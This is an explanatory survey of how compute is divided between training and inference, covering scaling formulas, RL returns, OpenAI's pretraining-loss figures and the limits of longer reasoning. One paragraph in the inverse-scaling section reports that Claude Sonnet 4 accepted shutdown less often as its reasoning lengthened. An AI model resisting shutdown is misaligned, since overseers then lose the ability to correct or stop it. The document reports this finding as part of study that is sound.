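Epoch AI proves the same result in terms of shares. Training should get ε / (1 + ε) of the compute, which is half when ε is 1, 54% when it is 1.16, and two-thirds when it is 2. Suppose a laboratory uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and ε is 1. It can deliver the same performance with 10 units of each by raising training tenfold and cutting inference tenfold, which reduces the total from 101 units to 20.

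The formula also implies that, at a rate of 1, the best amount of training compute rises with the square root of the number of queries, so a hundred times more queries justify ten times more training compute.

Epoch AI concludes that spending on training and spending on inference should differ by less than a factor of ten, unless the exchange rate is far from 1. Anthropic's reported compute spending in 2025, about 60% on training and research and 40% on inference, fits that prediction but supports it only weakly, because research includes many experiments besides the training of released models. The argument also assumes that developers can forecast demand and can still trade one kind of compute for the other. A developer that has already used every known way to make inference cheaper might have to spend most of its compute on inference.

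### Training a model for repeated attempts

The calculations so far don't vary a model's size and training data separately. But a developer who knows that users will make many attempts at each problem can design the model for repeated attempts. A smaller model is less likely to succeed on each attempt, but users can make more attempts for the same money.

Roberts and colleagues worked out the best compromise. They chose the number of parameters N, training tokens D and attempts k together, within two budgets:

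- 6ND must not exceed the training budget.
- 2Nk must not exceed the inference budget, which they measured per token of output.

Halving the size of the model therefore allows twice as many training tokens and twice as many attempts. To predict the benefit, they added a term for attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the negative logarithm of the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, averaged over problems. The ordinary Chinchilla rule balances only the second and third terms. The new term penalizes size, because a larger model leaves less of the budget for further attempts. The best model is therefore smaller and trained on more data than under the Chinchilla rule. A second method, which predicted coverage directly, gave an optimum with even more overtraining.

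The team fitted both methods to 106 models, including 21 they trained on unusually large amounts of data to test the prediction. When every model had the same two budgets, the best overtrained model beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks.

On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the winning model had 37 million parameters and the Chinchilla-style model had 455 million. With a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the small model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the large one on about 21. The inference budget allowed 27 attempts from the small model and about two from the large one. Coverage was 49.9% for the small model and 27.3% for the large one.

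Further training on three of the tasks reduced the recommended amount of overtraining but didn't remove the advantage. Overtrained models are harder to adapt, which probably explains the reduction.

All these models had fewer than a billion parameters, and many of their scores were tiny, such as the 0.14% and 0.07% compared on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The results also measure coverage, so their practical value depends on having a way to recognise a correct answer. The direction of the effect follows from the budgets and seems likely to hold for larger models, but the forecasts up to 10²⁵ FLOP are a long extrapolation.

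This reason for overtraining is separate from the desire to serve many users cheaply. A model meant for only a few hundred problems could still benefit from overtraining if each problem needs thousands of attempts.

### Why very small models are a poor bargain

For long answers, choosing a model by FLOP count alone favors one that is too small. Attention, which compares each token with earlier ones, requires nearly as many resources in a small model as in a large one, so shrinking the model a long way and generating more tokens doesn't work.

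While it writes, a transformer stores a set of numbers for every token in its context, called the KV cache, and reads them all again for each new token. The cost of writing L tokens is therefore roughly

2N × L + c × L²

where c depends on the size of the cache per token and on how fast the hardware can read memory. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, found that the second term dominates in long reasoning. It also favours large models. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the number of parameters increases the cache by only 18%. The 0.6-billion-parameter model needs 3.5 GB to store 32,000 tokens, nearly three times the size of the model itself, while the 32-billion-parameter model needs only 8 GB. The larger model has 53 times the parameters but a cache only 2.3 times as big.

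Sadhukhan and colleagues compared Qwen3 models on AIME, counting memory access as well as FLOP. Below about 14 billion parameters, moving to a larger model helped more than longer reasoning or more attempts. At 14 billion and above, additional compute was better used for longer reasoning or more attempts. For a set of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the threshold was 7 billion. Choosing models this way reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three, compared with choosing by FLOP alone.

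*Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2026) examined how to divide a fixed amount of memory between the model and its cache, and found a lower threshold of about 4.2 GB of parameters, the size of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 8-bit parameters. Below this threshold, a bigger model was a better use of memory than longer reasoning. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with 6,000 tokens of reasoning beat a 0.6-billion-parameter model with 18,000. Above the threshold, longer reasoning was better until accuracy stopped rising. Voting over several attempts used memory efficiently only for models at or above this size.

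The two thresholds differ partly because one study counted the time spent on calculation and memory access and the other counted memory capacity. Neither contradicts Roberts and colleagues, because their tiny models generated answers of only a few words and so built up almost no cache.

Design changes could move the thresholds. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that sparse attention, in which each new token reads only a selected part of the cache, raised accuracy on AIME by more than 50 percentage points at low budgets and by about 5 at high ones. Because each token costs less, a model can write more for the same money, which lowers the exchange rate without changing training compute.

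## What drove progress while pretraining slowed

Commercial models provide a rougher but much larger test than Hex or MATH of whether inference-time compute can substitute for pretraining. From 2023 to late 2025, most of OpenAI's base models barely improved at predicting the next token, while its products improved greatly at mathematics and programming. Most of that improvement came from something other than pretraining, and longer reasoning is the obvious candidate.

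### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI had trained each whole-numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times more compute than the one before. GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, came out in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that it was probably an attempt at GPT-5, which many people had expected as early as November 2023. Developers paid $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 times the price of GPT-4o, and smaller reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 at competition mathematics.

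GPT-5 followed that August. Its final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, a first for the series. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than 50-fold over the same period, but they didn't always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but didn't clearly outperform its rivals.

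These figures count only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the company was using more compute overall even as it put less into the final run of its flagship model.

One explanation is that pretraining had stopped producing gains. Loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 count against the strongest version of this idea. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5 has about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, while GPT-5.2 has about the same loss as GPT-4. GPT-4.5's large pretraining run had therefore lowered the loss, but it was expensive and did not give the model the skill at long problems that reinforcement learning (RL) gave to smaller models.

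Hardware may also have held large models back. A model with 1 trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 1,000 GB, while a standard server of the time had eight GPUs with 80 GB each, or 640 GB. Splitting a model across servers makes every token slower to generate. This slows RL as well as customer use, because the model has to generate huge numbers of attempts during training. Newer systems link 72 GPUs closely enough to avoid much of the delay. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have kept GPT-5 small partly to save on inference, but doubts this was the deciding factor, since the company could have trained a large model and then a smaller one to imitate it.

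Epoch AI puts more weight on how cheap it had become to improve a model after pretraining. Until reasoning models appeared, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, which includes RL and any other training of the finished base model. From about September 2024, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods achieved the same performance with roughly ten times less pretraining. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training matches what had previously taken $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough and excludes the cost of generating longer answers each time the model is used.

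OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because larger models take longer to test, good post-training data takes time to collect, and Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Epoch AI also expected the pause to be short. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, enough to go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. After that, adding post-training is as expensive as adding any other training. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

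These explanations can all be true, but only the first implies that larger base models had become useless. The others imply that developers had found cheaper improvements to make first.

### Better tokens or more of them

A reasoning model beats its base model partly because training improves what it writes at any given length and partly because it writes much more. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, separated the two effects for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. The analysis dates from October 2025 and assumes that the model's starting point was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each benchmark, it works like this:

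1. Plot scores against the number of output tokens on a logarithmic axis.
2. Draw a line through the reasoning model's scores at different lengths.
3. Read off the line at the length of the base model's answers. The gap between that score and the base model's actual score is the gain from training alone.
4. Attribute the rest of the improvement to longer output.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer output (points) | Share from longer output |
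|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of the AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest chains of thought were about 30 times the length of the base model's answers on MATH and more than ten times on GPQA Diamond.

Ho and Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the gain to training and half to output length. They compared the base model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched off. Even then, the reasoning model wrote about twice as much as the base model, so some of the apparent benefit of training came from length, which Ord's method corrects for.

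The 92% is the least reliable of the three shares, because scores can't keep following a straight line as they approach 0% or 100%. Ord found that with S-shaped curves, the gain from training was still much smaller than the gain from length. A wrong guess about the base model would probably strengthen the result, because a better base model would mean that RL contributed even less.

More seriously, the split depends on which change is counted first. Ord counts training first and output length second. If the base model would gain only 5 points on MATH from writing 30 times as much, counting length first would credit longer output with 5 of the 34 points, or 15% instead of 82%. Ord's charts plot the base model at only one output length, so they can't show how it would do at greater lengths. GPT-4o hardly benefited from voting over 64 attempts at AIME problems, which suggests that extra tokens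 help little without the right training.

The 82% is still the relevant number for a user deciding how much to spend, because it is the share of the improvement that disappears if the trained model has to answer as briefly as its predecessor. It doesn't mean that inference compute could have produced 82% of the improvement without the RL.

### The returns to more reinforcement learning

Developers could keep improving reasoning models by training them with more RL. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares this with longer reasoning, using the two charts from OpenAI's o1 announcement. On AIME, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain requires twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. By this estimate, it takes 10,000 times more RL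 compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

The estimate is sensitive to small differences in slope. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain needs about 4,000 times more RL compute. A later chart for o3 shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, which implies about 7,000 times more for the same gain. The general conclusion holds with either figure. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, which fits the rule if o3 had ten times as much RL.

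RL was still a bargain at first because it started from almost nothing. This is what a tenfold increase does to the total cost of training:

| RL compute before, relative to pretraining | RL compute after | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |

In the first row of the table, a developer pays 9% more for training and gets the same benefit as tripling the length of every answer, but by the last row the extra training is no longer a bargain. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company's RL compute already matched its pretraining compute. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind and that one more tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

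Ord then estimated that matching one generation of GPT, meaning 100 times more pretraining, would take a million times more RL compute. He assumed that 100 times more training is worth 1,000 times more inference, then doubled the orders of magnitude to convert inference to RL. In Jones's Hex result, 100 times more training replaced only about 225 times more inference, which the same conversion turns into about 50,000 times more RL compute. That increase is still far out of reach once RL dominates the training budget, but the twentyfold gap between the two estimates shows that the published data leave this number very uncertain.

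Epoch AI agreed in February 2026 that adding inference often seems more efficient than adding RL for tasks a model can already solve with more inference. But it objected that the estimate rests on slopes read from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost. Better algorithms and more varied training tasks have probably raised the returns to RL since then.

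In Khatri and colleagues' study of RL scaling, as Epoch AI describes it, an improved training method had more than twice the slope of DeepSeek's GRPO on comparable benchmarks. The experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3, so the slopes may not hold at that scale. If they did, the conclusion would change, because Ord's ratio comes from an RL slope half as steep as the one for inference. Doubling the RL slope would make a hundredfold increase in RL compute about as useful as a hundredfold increase in inference compute.

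RL also produces a kind of progress that the slopes don't measure. Epoch AI notes that it makes some tasks solvable that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of inference compute, including many in METR's test suite. The trained model often needs long outputs to do these tasks, so users also pay for inference. Epoch AI expects this cost to shrink because the price of a given level of capability has been falling quickly.

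### Causes that arrived together

It is hard to tell what drove progress by comparing successive public models, because developers changed several things at once. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but developers also used more inference compute and more RL over the same few months. Ord acknowledges a similar problem with comparing generations of reasoning models, since improvements from every other source would make RL's contribution look larger than it was.

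The fourth measure, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, improved at a steady rate throughout. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This steady rate would be consistent with much of the acceleration having come from longer runs with more feedback, but Epoch AI suggests instead that recent RL training has not focused on tasks of this type.

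In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist compares companies' progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The industry's best score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. The author asks whether large-scale RL for reasoning, which reached Anthropic a year later, caused both changes.

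If so, longer output alone can't have been enough to change Anthropic's trend, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, months before the change. But the scores are sparse and noisy, and AI help with programming had also become much more useful to developers by late 2025.

### Base-model loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

Until November 2026, outsiders had to guess the quality of OpenAI's base models from products that had also been trained with RL. Then *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published loss figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. On that view, loss is the best guide to underlying progress.

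OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of its own code, held out from training. It calls the measure log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the values. Raising e to the power of minus the loss turns each one into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct next token:

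| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Even small differences in loss matter because one wrongly predicted token can spoil a long program, and reducing loss takes a lot of compute. As a rough guide, under the power law that Kaplan and colleagues found for text in 2020, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would require almost 40 times more compute. Better data and algorithms can also reduce loss, so OpenAI may have used less than that.

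*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the loss figures, excluding an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and takes about one at the new rate.

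The ratio of seven depends on how the earlier years are averaged. The slow line implies a total fall of 0.07 to 0.09 between 2022 and February 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, so nearly all the progress in the slow period came at its beginning. OpenAI's main models then barely improved for almost three years, except for GPT-4.5. The 2026 rate is extraordinary compared with those years, but much less so compared with the step to GPT-4, which equals about half a year of progress at the 2026 rate.

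Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining had kept improving and had merely become boring. GPT-4.5 supports that reading, since its loss fell when OpenAI paid for a larger run. GPT-5.2 is harder to reconcile with it, because its base model was no better than GPT-4's on this measure after almost three years.

However, pretraining can improve even when the loss stays flat. If better methods let a developer reach GPT-4's loss with a much smaller model, the chart shows no change, but each token takes less compute to generate. This makes long reasoning more practical, so pretraining research may have contributed to inference scaling. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP, which would reveal such gains.

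### Why the loss began to fall

The sudden turn may reflect OpenAI catching up on pretraining. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong reply to METR's analysis, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had far more compute than its earlier runs had used, so it could follow a successful run with larger ones within months. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to know that it is true.

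If this explanation is right, part of the steep line is a backlog of progress from 2024 and 2025, and the pace should ease once OpenAI has worked through it. The fall could continue if better algorithms or AI research assistants are causing it. The loss figures cover less than a year since the break, so they fit both explanations.

Data may have been as important as compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public dataset and a published training recipe, including the network design and training algorithm, from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different data.

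Newer data gave the same performance with 12.0 times less compute, and newer recipes with 3.7 times less. The two effects were nearly independent, so the combined gain was about 44 times, which means efficiency almost doubled every year. The early data was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 data came from the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

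Patel and Han warn against applying the ratio to leading models. Small models benefit more from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity. For large models, strict filtering leaves too little data, and repeating the same pages works worse than adding mediocre ones. New designs also let very large training runs work at all, a benefit that an efficiency figure doesn't capture. The study ends in 2025 and leaves out synthetic data (text written by models), so it can't explain OpenAI's 2026 results. It does show that small models' benchmark scores can improve a great deal without larger training runs.

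Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, because the test set consists of code and recent models train on more of it. A model could get better at predicting code without getting better at predicting anything else. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some reassurance. It compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and reports that their losses on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated. But OpenAI may have shifted its training data more than the makers of those models did.

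Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.90 to about 0.95, enough to cancel two years of progress at the slow rate. Such an error would make the standstill after GPT-4 look worse than it was, but it would not produce the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small.

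The best check would be the same measurement from another company. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published by Anthropic on 4 December 2026, includes a loss curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. The two companies' losses can't be compared directly because they were measured on different data with different tokenizers, but both companies now report that their base models are improving.

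### What longer reasoning did not replace

GPT-4o and o3 come close to a controlled comparison. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that their pretraining losses were roughly the same, while their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica credits much of the difference to RL, which also made o3's long chains of thought possible. In Epoch AI's table of record ECI scores, the record rose from 147 for o3 to 150 for GPT-5 and 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025), although GPT-5.2's base model was still near GPT-4's level.

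For more than a year, OpenAI's models improved mostly through RL and longer reasoning rather than lower pretraining loss. These methods substituted for larger pretraining runs on a commercial scale, most of all in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

Among open-weight models, better base models continued to matter even while reasoning attracted most of the attention. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted their ECI scores from the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) didn't depend on lower loss. That part includes RL, longer reasoning and training on the outputs of stronger models. The rest accompanied improvements in base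 models. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.

Longer reasoning also leaves the base model unchanged. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports that a chain of thought does not reduce the loss a model achieves. Epoch AI observes that models are rapidly getting better at problems they have to solve in a single pass through the network, without writing any steps. RL doesn't seem to be the cause, and the trend may require larger models. A stronger base model gets more done per token, so it can do more with the same inference budget.

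Researchers disagree about how much more pretraining the next advances need. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into an AI researcher better than any human. Pachocki sees reasoning as a way to harness what pretraining provides, which suggests that more pretraining is needed. OpenAI's record fits a middle position. RL and inference got far more out of base models at GPT-4's level than most people expected in 2023, but the company still went back to building better base models as soon as it could.

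## Where extra inference compute stops helping

Performance can level off for several reasons as inference compute increases. The model may lack a necessary skill, in which case it needs better training, or a flawed test may be hiding further gains.

### Problems too long for the model

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how fast success falls as a problem gets longer. They tested five models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. The models had to do simple things to a list of n items:

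- add up n numbers
- check whether n brackets are properly nested
- say whether a string of n binary digits has an odd or even number of ones
- find the number at a given position in a list

The lists ran from 2 to 500 items, and the models could write up to 75,000 tokens. For each model, the success rate fell roughly exponentially:

p(n) = p_∞ + (p₀ − p_∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the success rate on the shortest problems and p_∞ is the level it settles at on long ones, which can be 50% where guessing works. The decay scale ν is the number of items over which the gap between the success rate and p_∞ shrinks to 37% of its initial value. For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. A constant risk of error at each number would produce this kind of curve, and the fitted values correspond to a risk of about 3.7% per number for the smallest model and 0.27% for the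 largest.

Correct answers from the larger models were not reliably shorter, so an answer from the largest model takes about 47 times the compute of one from the smallest. The table compares the models at equal compute, assuming that p₀ is 100%, p_∞ is zero and attempts are independent.

| Numbers to add | 1.5 billion parameters, one attempt | 1.5 billion parameters, at least one of 47 attempts | 70 billion parameters, one attempt |
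|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 39% | 100% | 93% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 66% | 76% |
| 200 | 0.05% | 2.4% | 58% |
| 500 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 25% |

With a perfect checker, the small model is the better choice for short sums but useless for long ones. Each tenfold increase in attempts lets it handle sums with about 61 more numbers at the same coverage. Snell and colleagues likewise found that extra inference compute did little for a small model on the hardest MATH problems.

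Making the model larger works better, though with diminishing returns. For addition, ν grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so doubling the parameters multiplied ν by 1.61. On the other three tasks, ν also grew less than proportionally to the number of parameters.

The models in this study stopped reasoning on their own, so the study does not show what would happen if they had to reason for longer. The five models also came from two base families, which may account for part of the trend with model size.

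Better training can raise this limit substantially, because small gains in accuracy per step compound over a long task. In the tests in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps. R1 completed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

### Tasks with nothing to check against

Longer reasoning can correct a mistake only if the model can notice it, just as repeated attempts depend on a good verifier. This probably explains why HealthBench scores plateau early. For some tasks, the information needed for a good answer also isn't available yet.

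Choosing stocks is one task where extra inference compute stops helping. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite score 100 US stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024. A simulated portfolio bought the ten stocks with the highest scores, bet against the ten with the lowest and held each position for five days. The models saw price and trading data, news articles, or news articles with the company names removed. Chen and Wang compared low reasoning effort with none (or the minimum, for Gemini) and kept everything else fixed.

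None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain after trading costs. The largest estimated gain was 0.06 percentage points a day, for DeepSeek with price data, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to +0.20.

The researchers also repeated the model calls on 48 of the days. With company names removed, low effort reduced DeepSeek's return in all three runs, by an average of 0.09 percentage points a day (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.16). GPT's result changed sign between runs. Even at maximum effort, DeepSeek did no better than it did without reasoning.

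These results are weak evidence that reasoning is useless for investing. Chen and Wang would have counted a gain of 0.0025 percentage points a day as worthwhile, and the intervals are too wide to rule out a gain of that size. The one result showing harm may be due to chance, since they made many comparisons. GPT averaged fewer than 50 reasoning tokens per task, so its results are little evidence about long reasoning. DeepSeek is the better test because it averaged more than 16,000.

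The experiment shows that reasoning can change a model's choices without making them measurably better. No amount of reasoning can reveal next week's news, though a stronger model might get more out of the same news.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In the simplest, the model has to count an apple and an orange, so the answer is always two, but the prompt also contains irrelevant mathematics or Python code.

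To vary reasoning length, the team either asked the model for a certain amount of reasoning or collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. The first method is the better test of whether longer reasoning causes errors, because a model that is already confused may write more. When asked to reason for longer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% when the prompt contained irrelevant mathematics, and to about 80% when it contained irrelevant code. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but asking it to reason for longer did not produce the same drop.

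OpenAI's o3 was mostly stable on this task, but it had trouble with questions that imitated famous paradoxes and had trivial answers. One question described people in a room who might share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models treated this as the birthday paradox and began a complicated calculation. o3 did better when extra distractions made the paradox harder to recognise.

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours were by far the best predictor, but with longer reasoning Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predict little. Adding 8 or 16 examples of real students with their grades largely fixed this. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, the longest answers were usually less accurate than the shortest and often contained aimless guessing and repeated second thoughts.

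Longer reasoning can also change a model's answers about itself. On questions about being shut down, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. Answers to most other safety questions showed no clear trend.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high at every length. The models date from 2025, but newer ones don't always benefit from more effort either. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, high effort raised OpenAI's Sol's accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%. On the interactive visual puzzles of *TuringSpace* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 29.6% and 33.6% at every effort level.

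### Higher effort and lost successes

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at different effort settings on mathematics, science questions and two sets of agent tasks. Higher effort usually increased the total number of tasks solved, but models often failed on tasks they had solved at lower effort. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at "xhigh" that it had failed at "high", but failed eight that it had solved at "high".

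Many of these reversals, in which a lower setting solves a task that a higher one fails, may be luck. If a task has an 80% chance of success at both settings, there is a 16% chance of a reversal. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting. They also examined another software benchmark with four runs per setting and found that reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The study therefore shows that paying for the top setting doesn't guarantee success on tasks that a cheaper one solved, but it doesn't show that more effort makes any particular task harder.

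Extra inference compute can also waste a lot of money on easy tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. Part of the extra spending went on agents checking their work, which they did more at high effort whether or not they succeeded.

A better policy is to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if the answer fails a reliable check. This matched or beat always using the top setting for every model and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%. Some of the benefit comes from the second attempt itself. On the other software benchmark, two attempts at high effort solved 79.9% of tasks, compared with 76.8% for the low-then-high policy, but cost 59% more.

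### Time

A model writes a chain of thought one token at a time. At 100 tokens per second, a billion tokens take 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. Parallel copies can shorten this only if parts of the work don't depend on one another:

| Share of the billion tokens that must come in sequence | Time with 100 copies | Time with unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 days | Almost none |
| 1% | 2.3 days | 1.2 days |
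| 10% | 12.6 days | 11.6 days |
| 50% | 58 days | 58 days |

Separate attempts at one problem can all run in parallel, but a proof in which each lemma depends on the one before is mostly sequential. Extra copies of the model can explore alternatives, but they can't start on the last step before the earlier ones are finished.

Agents can use large token budgets in less time than the totals suggest. In the earlier compaction example, only about 3% of the tokens were new text, and a transformer can reread the rest in parallel, far faster than it can write. With the same share of new text, a billion-token run contains about 32 million new tokens, which would take less than four days to write. This helps explain how the MirrorCode leaderboard can allow 10 billion tokens in seven days, or more than 16,000 per second.

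Faster hardware shortens the sequential part too. For each new token, the chips must read the model's active parameters from memory. If these take up 100 GB and the chips can read 10,000 GB per second, the model can write at most about 100 tokens per second when it produces them one by one. Faster memory raises that limit, and so does splitting the model across more chips, until communication between the chips becomes the bottleneck. Hardware ten times faster would cut a 116-day computation to less than 12 days, but it would not shorten a laboratory experiment or the wait for a person to reply.

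Deadlines make much shorter delays matter. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested models on 36 tasks in the video game League of Legends, which keeps running while the model reasons. GPT-6 Astra completed nine tasks at low effort, nine at medium and six at high, while its response time more than doubled from low to high. The drop of three tasks could be chance, but the extra reasoning clearly didn't make up for the delay. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), the share of Claude Haiku 5.5's answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high effort. Reasoning still improved the model's decisions. It chose the best final action in 668 of 1,200 cases with reasoning, compared with 74 without.

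Extra inference compute also makes users wait. Sun and colleagues valued users' time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. For software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, including the waiting time raised the average cost at the model's highest tested effort from $1.24 to $4.62. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else during the wait of about six minutes.

### Limits created by the test

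In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported an apparent hard limit on reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that point they also began to reason less, although most of their token budget remained.

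Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the test, which required them to list every move. A Tower of Hanoi with N disks needs at least 2^N − 1 moves, at about ten tokens each. The last column below shows how often a model would finish without a mistake if it had a 99.5% chance of getting each move right, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them | Chance of no mistake |
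|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost 0% |
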